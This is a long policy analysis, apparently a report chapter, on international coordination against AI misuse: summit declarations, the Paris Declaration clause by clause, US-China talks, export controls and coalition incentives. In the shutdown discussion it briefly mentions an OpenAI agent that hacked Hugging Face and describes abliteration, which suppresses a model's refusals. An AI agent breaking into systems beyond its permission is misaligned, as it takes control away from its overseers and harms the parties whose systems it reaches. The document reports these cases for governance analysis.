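The Lisbon case is a simple test of Mengesha's registry. Suppose the thief attacks 20 hospitals in five countries in one night. The developer plans to close the account at once. Portugal's cyber agency plans to publish the attacker's internet addresses within an hour. Dutch police plan to ask everyone to keep quiet for two days while they copy the server. The registry would be useful even with only these three participants, because anyone who reads their plans side by side can see that the first two would ruin the third,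 and the parties can then settle the order of events in an exercise.

The registry would help less when governments want to keep their plans secret. If Washington had filed a plan for suspending foreign access to a model, hospitals abroad could have arranged a substitute before June. But no registry could have made Washington file one, and Mengesha concedes that vagueness is useful in bargaining. Attackers could also use the plans. If a developer investigates only after ten complaints, a thief who reads its plan could stop at nine. Mengesha would restrict who can see the plans, but anyone without access couldn't use them to coordinate.

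The deposits conflict with the rest of the proposal. Mengesha wants to start with whoever is willing, but few companies will volunteer for a scheme that fines them for breaking a promise they didn't have to make. Without any penalty, however, some will file impressive plans that they can't carry out, as Mengesha also expects. Unannounced exercises are probably the better check at first, because they show whether a company that has promised to answer within an hour does so.

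Nobody has tried the registry, so the evidence for it comes from other fields and from experiments. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate games, groups that exchanged pledges usually avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, but not when it was highly uncertain. Filed plans may likewise help most with familiar attacks, such as ransomware in hospitals, and least with the unprecedented disasters that worry Mengesha most. Mengesha thinks a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now and suggests starting within one country or between two, such as Britain and the United States. If an attacker used a downloaded Chinese model, such a registry would have no plan from the developer, but hospitals, hosting companies and police could still follow their own plans.

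## What governments and companies have agreed to so far

Treaties against cybercrime commit governments to help one another after an attack, but no treaty sets out what AI developers must do to prevent one. On prevention, governments and companies have signed only declarations that no court can enforce, at four global summits since 2023 and several smaller meetings in 2026.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

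At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that people could misuse advanced AI to cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading developers that governments should test models before release. Several developers have since let UK AISI do so.

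Companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and others from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary safety commitments, according to TVC News. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit that states when a severe risk, such as help with a biological weapon, becomes intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, promised to work on their own shared risk thresholds.

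Governments were supposed to settle those thresholds in Paris in February 2025, but they didn't. 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain refused to sign, partly because the text didn't deal adequately with national security. The US didn't sign either, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* calls a leaked draft "vague, fluffy" and cites a report that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk or the United Nations.

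In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Companies promised to publish data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Better testing in languages such as Hindi or Kiswahili would help against misuse, since safeguards can work less well in some languages than in others. Neither the governments nor the companies agreed on a level of risk that should stop a model's release.

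### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to publish safety frameworks, which they did in the days before the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs. xAI published only a draft, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, missed the deadline.

The promise to hold back dangerous models has lasted less well. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is the weakest-link problem again, and Anthropic is right that one company's pause protects nobody for long if a rival is a few months behind. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

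It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and can loosen one and still claim to be below it. No outside body is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken its promise. Anthropic's argument is compatible with a conditional promise, in which several developers agree to pause only if the others do, but the Seoul signatories never made a promise of that kind.

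### Washington and Beijing resume talks

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, then none for two years. In May 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue. The official Chinese announcement gave no agenda. But *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, notes that China's ambassador in Washington had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests interest in more than keeping models away from criminals.

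The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House that month, Trump and Xi agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither side has said publicly who will staff the alert channel or what happens after an alert.

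Suppose a gang uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals. The Chinese government can't see the attack, so the US government would have to warn it. The Chinese government could then help find the attackers if they were in China, or press the developer to strengthen its next model, but it couldn't recall the one already released. If one of the two governments was behind the attack, it would be very unlikely to report it through the channel.

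Exchanging test methods could achieve more, because Chinese testers can examine a Chinese model before its developer publishes the weights.

### The lunch at Evian

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. President Emmanuel Macron invited the heads of leading AI companies and looked for a way to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

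Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Canada backed the coalition but that no binding commitments followed. According to the German Marshall Fund, the coalition would set binding safety rules, arrange structured access to advanced models, keep advanced chips from adversaries and cooperate against hacking and bioterrorism. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Trump and senior officials also discussed a US-led effort to coordinate standards.

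The three executives disagree about who should make the final decision on releasing a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals with existing regulators. Amodei wants a US agency that can block a model immediately, like the one that oversees aviation. Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government supervises, like the one for American stockbrokers. Altman wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

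Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the companies' offer only if officials and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Otherwise the largest developers could write rules to suit themselves. A coalition designed to exclude adversaries would also leave out the Chinese developers who publish the most capable open-weight models, so it couldn't add much preparation time by controlling releases.

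The G7 leaders' own texts address a narrower kind of misuse. One of their nine declarations, on protecting minors, includes coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The leaders didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for companies to report how they manage risks, although the group had updated it in May.

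### The United Nations

The UN has divided the work between scientists and diplomats. Its scientific panel has 40 members from all regions and presented its first report in July. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

Diplomats met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed AI adoption and economic growth, while the EU warned against a race to the bottom. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has three years.

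On 23 September the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. The council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Tanner and colleagues report that experts convened by Brookings in July doubted the UN's September meetings would achieve much unless those two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

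### The September call

Two days before the Security Council met, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
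- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing. Most of the countries calling for mandatory tests therefore have few frontier developers to which the tests would apply. The first demand also adds little for signatories in the EU, because the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them.

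### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, where companies signed a declaration alongside governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an early count of six governments and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI.

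In the first of the declaration's three parts, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on hacking, CBRN misuse and loss of control. The text doesn't mention fraud or fake sexual images, which already have many victims. The signatories point to the existing Network of national institutes as the place to compare test methods. They don't say who will write the framework or by when.

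The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether the repository exists. But each signatory decides which findings are sensitive, so a developer could publish its scores on public hacking puzzles and withhold all its biology results.

In the second part, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only with standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so developers in countries without such standards have none to comply with. In France, the standards include the duties in the AI Act.

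Under the declaration, developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and the risks they know of. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". No one but the developer decides what is appropriate, so if the declaration had been in force in September, when Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, the company could have argued that it was complying.

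The clause on shutting models down is firmer and requires developers to be able to stop any model "within their control", including during training and internal use. That covers cases like the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, and both companies have signed. It doesn't cover copies of open-weight models that other people run. For those, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards, for example through abliteration, which finds and suppresses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. They don't promise to test how dangerous a model is once its safeguards are removed.

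Governments "recognize the need" for laws on who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Such a law could help a hospital in Lisbon recover its losses from a foreign developer, but recognising the need for one does not help the hospital.

In the third part of the declaration, the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential". They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious ones, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The only firm commitment here is that governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels. If Anthropic saw a user stealing records from a hospital in Oslo, the declaration wouldn't oblige it to warn Norway, let alone within a set time, even though both have signed.

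The Paris Call contains no deadline, capability threshold or penalty. The French group CeSIA said that it lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The version from the French president's office, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version omits the word. None of the commitments sets up a way to verify anything.

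### September and November compared

| | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Who is supposed to act | Companies, governments and UN members in general | The signatories themselves |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with enough access for independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
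| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Signatories strengthen existing arrangements and explore a new one |
| New institution | UN members explore one that could verify compliance | None |
| Deadline, threshold or penalty | None | None |

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both lists. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed in September but are missing from the November list, while Britain, France and Japan appear only on the November list.

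The September signatories made stronger demands, but mostly of others. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic made promises about their own conduct, with much weaker wording on testing. The companies may have insisted on the weaker wording, but France, Britain and Japan may also have wanted it, since they hadn't signed the September call either.

### Why the largest players stayed out

Bessent took part in the Paris discussions by video, but the United States didn't sign. Vance voiced the administration's wider objections at the 2025 summit, where he complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws on US tech companies" and said that "America cannot and will not accept that", according to Computer Weekly. The United States does sign international texts that it has shaped. In June it and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI that favoured growth.

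China is setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presents as a way to help other countries develop AI at home. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. No Western country joined, and few African ones did. Some experts at the Brookings discussion thought it was mainly for show and said that China's open-weight models had done more for other countries than its diplomacy. A declaration that treats removing safeguards from such models as a risk is awkward for China's government, which promotes them. But China has signed broad texts before, at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi.

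Google's and Meta's reasons have to be inferred from their other decisions. Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and both companies joined the White House accord on internal controls and audits, so neither rejects voluntary commitments altogether. Hassabis prefers standards that begin with an American body. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code because of legal uncertainty, and it could have the same worry about promising "strict compliance" with whatever standards national authorities recognise.

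### What countries without frontier developers want

Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two goals overlap, though, because a country can't judge a warning about a new model if nobody there can test the model, and its hospitals can't act on the warning without staff to install a fix.

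Leaders discussed these concerns at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share, and stronger institutions to manage AI risks, especially in the global South. They also backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

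At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that others could learn from them. His request adds a deadline, November 2027, that the Paris Declaration lacks, but he can't oblige governments to meet it.

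Participants at the Brookings meeting said that many of the countries that joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, also want reassurance that the US government won't cut off their access to models again.

### Whether such texts change what anyone does

The case that these commitments are empty rests on what governments and companies did when keeping them became difficult. Governments dropped their shared thresholds at the first summit where they were due, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitments when competition was intense. A single request from the White House interrupted the British tests that developers had agreed to in principle since Bletchley. The signatures also fit Barrett's warning that a long list of signatories may mean an agreement requires little. More than 80 governments signed the New Delhi declaration, which required almost nothing of them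 on misuse, while only nine signed the Paris Declaration, which required somewhat more.

Supporters can point to rules and institutions that followed earlier promises. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul. Legislators noted in the law that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. This would have made it hard for a company to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. The Seoul summit also led to the Network.

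The declarations may not have caused the laws. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the Bletchley declaration, and California might have acted anyway. The timing of the safety frameworks is better evidence that voluntary commitments have an effect, because three large companies published theirs just before a deadline they had accepted. Voluntary agreements seem able to get companies to put policies in writing and governments to set up offices, especially when there is a deadline and anyone can check the result. They have been much less effective at getting companies to hold back a model.

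By that standard, the most promising parts of the Paris Declaration are the public repository and the common format for test results. A deadline would make both more likely to appear. Governments could set one at the second UN dialogue in May 2027 or during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use that presidency to broker a global agreement on AI.

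## How a coalition can bring in countries that stay out

A declaration has no effect on a country that doesn't sign it. Suppose ten governments require their AI developers to block requests for help attacking hospital networks, while a company in an eleventh country sells that help to anyone. In Barrett's basic model, the eleventh government does best by staying out. The ten can try to get it to join by closing their markets to it, withholding chips and models, publicly listing it as a weak jurisdiction, or offering it money and expertise. Governments have tried all four methods on older problems.

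### Access to the market

A coalition can refuse a company's products until they meet its rules, as the EU AI Act allows. It can also refuse certain products from a whole country until its government adopts the rules, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 they stopped importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later they also stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries and importing products made there that contained them. So each time a country joined, refrigerator makers outside the treaty lost more customers and suppliers. The treaty began with 24 countries and the European Community. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

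The trade rules explain only part of the success, because rich countries also had strong reasons of their own to act and poorer ones received money. But the rules removed the incentive for non-members to host factories that members had closed, which would have been the main form of leakage.

Closing a market also hurts the coalition. Companies that build on a cheap foreign model would have to replace it, and the other country might retaliate. The ban would pressure a developer that wants paying customers in the coalition, but it would put very little pressure on one that gives its weights away, because customs officers can't stop a file the way they can stop physical goods.

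Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is also easier to detect than cheating on an AI standard. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned chemical, CFC-11, than it would have if everyone were complying. A year later they traced 40–60% of the rise in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Testers can examine a published AI model, but no instrument can detect one that a company or a spy agency uses in private.

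### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes spread a market's rules without any pressure on their governments. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe what happens when firms follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more. For example, after the EU restricted lead in electronics in 2006, many manufacturers also removed it from products they sold elsewhere.

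Bradford lists five conditions. The market must be too large to give up, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. Whatever the rules cover must be unable to move away easily, so rules about what consumers buy work better than taxes on capital. Finally, making different versions for different places must be difficult or expensive.

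The EU has about 450 million people, so few companies that sell AI can ignore it. Enforcement is less certain, since the EU's AI Office is short of staff. Whether developers also apply an EU-required safeguard in other countries depends on the safeguard. A developer that removes pathogen research from its training data is unlikely to train a second model with that research for customers in Brazil. But a filter on requests is a separate program, which the developer can switch on in the EU and off in Brazil.

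In January 2026, after the outcry over sexualised pictures from Grok, X stopped Grok's account, for all users worldwide, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It blocked generating pictures of real people in bikinis only where that is illegal.

The best evidence for a Brussels effect in AI is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice. Testing a model for the EU also reveals dangers it poses to customers elsewhere. But all three companies had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so the EU may mostly have made an existing practice harder to abandon. South Korea and California regulate models by training compute, as the EU does, but their threshold is higher than the EU's and matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

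However, companies have delayed or withheld some products in the EU. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models directly. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU about five months after the United States, a delay the company blamed on EU competition rules. Neither case was mainly about the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. But both companies found it practical to treat Europe differently, which the last condition rules out. The EU has also postponed some of its AI rules, so for now it has fewer strict rules to spread.

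A Brussels effect is therefore most likely for safeguards that developers build in during training, and only where the developer needs European customers.

### Access to chips and models

Countries that make something scarce can agree to sell it only to buyers who meet their conditions. Advanced AI chips suit this approach. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

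Chip suppliers lose sales when exports are restricted. In 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government began requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Buyers can respond by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad or developing chips of their own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

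A government can cut off access to a closed model, as the US did with its June order, much faster than it can cut off a supply of chips. But a commentary published by the German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, so customers who lose access can switch to those.

The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons, is the closest precedent for coordinating against CBRN misuse of AI. It formed in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the EU, keep common lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment that need an export licence. If one member denies a licence, the others consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so a buyer can't simply turn to another member. AI developers have no comparable rule for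 customers they turn away.

The group's lists didn't stop the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan was a member, but the cult bought its chemicals at home through front companies. Export controls likewise don't cover AI companies' domestic customers. An attacker also needs to obtain a model's weights only once, whereas a chemical weapons programme has to keep buying ingredients.

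The problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses (dual-use goods), is instead obstruction by a member. The arrangement replaced a Cold War club of 17 countries that wanted to give Russia better access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. It now has 42 participants, including Russia, and any one of them can block a new listing, as the Japanese company TIMEWELL explains. Russia has vetoed new listings of dual-use goods since 2022, including quantum technology and advanced chipmaking tools, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The other participants can't easily expel Russia because it would not vote for its own removal, according to an analysis that WorldECR (2024) describes.

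Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have started to work around its veto. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced a framework for controls that willing countries adopt together, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The EU and Britain have since adopted largely matching lists. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that the Arrangement and the three other main export-control groups could still make small updates. But a veto that delays a listing by three years would matter far more for AI, because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months.

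### Listing weak jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created to fight money laundering, punishes countries mainly by publishing their names. It evaluates each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list", and one that doesn't cooperate can go on the "black list". Foreign banks face more checks and more legal risk when they deal with a listed country, so some reduce their business there, even though grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions.

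*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, based on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Earlier studies had often found little or no effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a smaller drop of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP.

For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, the first estimate means losing $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter and the second means losing $325–650 million. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because banks often anticipate a listing and pull back early, and Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the additional effect of the formal announcement. They also found that countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks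 are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Countries are put on the FATF grey list because their controls are weak, and weak controls may deter investors even without a listing. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) therefore warns against treating every correlation between greylisting and economic outcomes as an effect of the listing. It found mostly negative correlations from 2008 to 2015, but some positive ones later.

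Listing seems to produce reforms. Four African countries left the grey list together after changes such as better supervision of financial institutions in Burkina Faso and more sharing of financial intelligence in Mozambique, according to Global Finance. But a country can pass laws to satisfy inspectors and barely enforce them. Some money moves to informal channels, though Kida and Paetzold found that this explained only a small part of the drop. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that they measured financial flows, so their results don't show that listing reduces money laundering.

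An AI grey list could name countries that let companies sell unfiltered models or ignore foreign requests to shut down attackers' servers. Cloud companies, payment companies and insurers would take the role of the banks. They might run more checks on customers in a listed country, which would put pressure on its government at little cost to the coalition. But international payments mostly have to go through banks, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can run it without anyone's permission.

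The list would also put the least pressure on the countries that matter most. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their analysis because of its size and other unusual features. Their 7.6% figure is not evidence that a listing would sway Beijing or Washington. A listing could also hurt a poor country that wants to police its AI services but can't afford to.

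### Money and expertise

A coalition can bring in some countries by helping them comply. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries got ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and a fund paid the additional cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up the fund. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, a modest sum for a programme that has lasted 35 years and covers most of the world.

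Paying countries to join costs money, and generous payments give other countries a reason to hold out for more. Recipients can also take the money and do little, so donors need to pay for results they can check. Donors to the ozone fund could check that a factory had closed a production line. Donors to an AI fund could check that a hospital had installed its security updates, or that a DNA supplier had caught test orders for dangerous sequences. They would struggle to check that a developer had abandoned a private model.

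In March 2026 the US State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure for AI supply chains abroad, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish that the government had spent any of the $250 million. Neither project is meant to stop people misusing models, though better cargo checks could make chip smuggling harder.

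Sharing expertise costs a coalition less than giving money, and much of that expertise doesn't help attackers. A national institute can train foreign testers, and a cyber agency can help a hospital in Nairobi repair its network. Such help is unlikely to persuade China to join, since it has plenty of experts and would probably care more about access to chips.

### An allied partnership or an inspection body

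The German Marshall Fund commentary calls for a coalition of countries that together control the key parts of the AI supply chain. They would agree on common rules for access to models, safety requirements and export controls. The commentary argues that existing export-control groups can't keep up with AI because they have too many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. It doesn't set out the voting rules that would determine whether the new group could act any faster.

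*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes circles of different sizes. The smallest would grow out of the cooperation between the American and British institutes. Its members would study how enemies might use the most advanced AI and develop countermeasures, partly by building models designed to do harm to learn how to stop them. They would have to keep much of this work secret.

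A wider group would consist of countries that supply computing power. Zelikow and colleagues compare it with President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative of 1953, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. In an AI version, leading producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accepted safeguards. Zelikow and colleagues consider this idea without endorsing it. If China set up an AI safety institute, however, they would welcome it into a suppliers' group.

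Belfield goes further and describes an international agency that would inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material:

1. Countries require developers to report large training runs and assess their risks.
2. The agency sets common safeguards and checks whether each country enforces them.
3. Suppliers give every advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. Inspectors check samples at random.
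4. Only countries that the agency has certified may import advanced chips.

Inspectors could also send mathematical challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. The challenges would reveal nothing about the owner's legitimate work. The largest runs would be hard to hide because they use so much power. Belfield calculates that a run possible by 2030 could need five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

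That would help with some misuse, because a government could require the developer to test a model before finishing or releasing it. It wouldn't help find a criminal running a downloaded model on a few rented machines. Belfield also concedes that the scheme becomes less useful if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if developers can spread training over many small sites.

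The nuclear precedent is also mixed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while accepting inspections of its declared sites. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement. They think it is too early to copy the nuclear system, partly because companies rather than governments control the most advanced AI. Belfield accepts that building the new institutions could take decades but argues that countries can build them in small steps.

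### The November accord on supply chains

On 15 November 2026 the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the US State Department lists ten signatories: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The Financial Times counted nine, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The difference is Singapore, which is missing from the names in InternetUA's summary of the Financial Times story, *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

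The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and infrastructure that need protection. The technology includes components, software and know-how that could give a hostile state a military advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories also promised to enforce their national rules more strongly and proposed five working groups, one of them on security and resilience. The text states that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". It refers to economic coercion and unfair trade practices but doesn't name China.

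These measures address theft, sabotage and dependence on hostile suppliers, rather than criminals using AI to do things like rob a hospital. The group could still become the basis for a supplier club if its members later agreed to sell chips only to countries whose developers met safety conditions. It would then need the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, but neither was among the ten. InternetUA reports that the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

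The Pax Silica initiative had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by June, according to Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call it unfocused and too centred on the United States, and point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but Bean thinks it is better placed than other groups of its kind. Tao (2026) reports in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* that the European Commission has confirmed that the initiative's founding declaration isn't legally binding. French critics have described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

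### A small strict club or a broad weak one

In June, 35 countries signed Pax Silica's broad statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Five months later, only ten signed its more specific text on protecting technology.

Suppose a strict club's developers supply 60% of the capable models that attackers could use, and its safeguards stop 80% of the misuse of those models. The club would then prevent 48% of all misuse if nobody switched to another model. A broad agreement that covers 95% of models but stops only 20% of their misuse would prevent 19%. The strict club prevents more misuse unless about 60% or more of the attackers it blocks succeed with an outside model instead. A skilled hacking group is more likely to switch than a casual fraudster.

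China is the hardest case. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that excluding China "will only raise costs and slow innovation" and that companies in the countries excluding it will lose customers. Many Western critics of export controls make the related argument that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them, and customers who lose an American model will adopt a Chinese one. The coalition would then have given up its influence and created a rival supplier it can't restrict.

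Supporters of a strict club reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway. In 2015, seven years before the main US controls on AI chips, its government set a target of 70% self-sufficiency. Even if the controls only slow China down, they give defenders more time. If China joined a club that decided by consensus, it could also block new rules, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

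The evidence so far doesn't settle the argument. By UK AISI's estimate, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were closer to the best closed ones at hacking by July 2026 than through most of 2025. The controls didn't stop Chinese developers from narrowing the gap, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The reply is also stronger for chips than for finished models, because a factory for advanced chips takes years to build, while a customer can switch to a Chinese model in an afternoon.

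The Montreal Protocol eventually became both broad and strict. Its first version required members only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Members agreed to a full phase-out three years later, when substitutes looked practical and poorer countries had been promised money. An AI coalition could likewise start with modest rules and tighten them, if no single member could veto the changes. But countries could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A government that regards advanced AI as essential to its military and economy will want much more in return for accepting limits on it.
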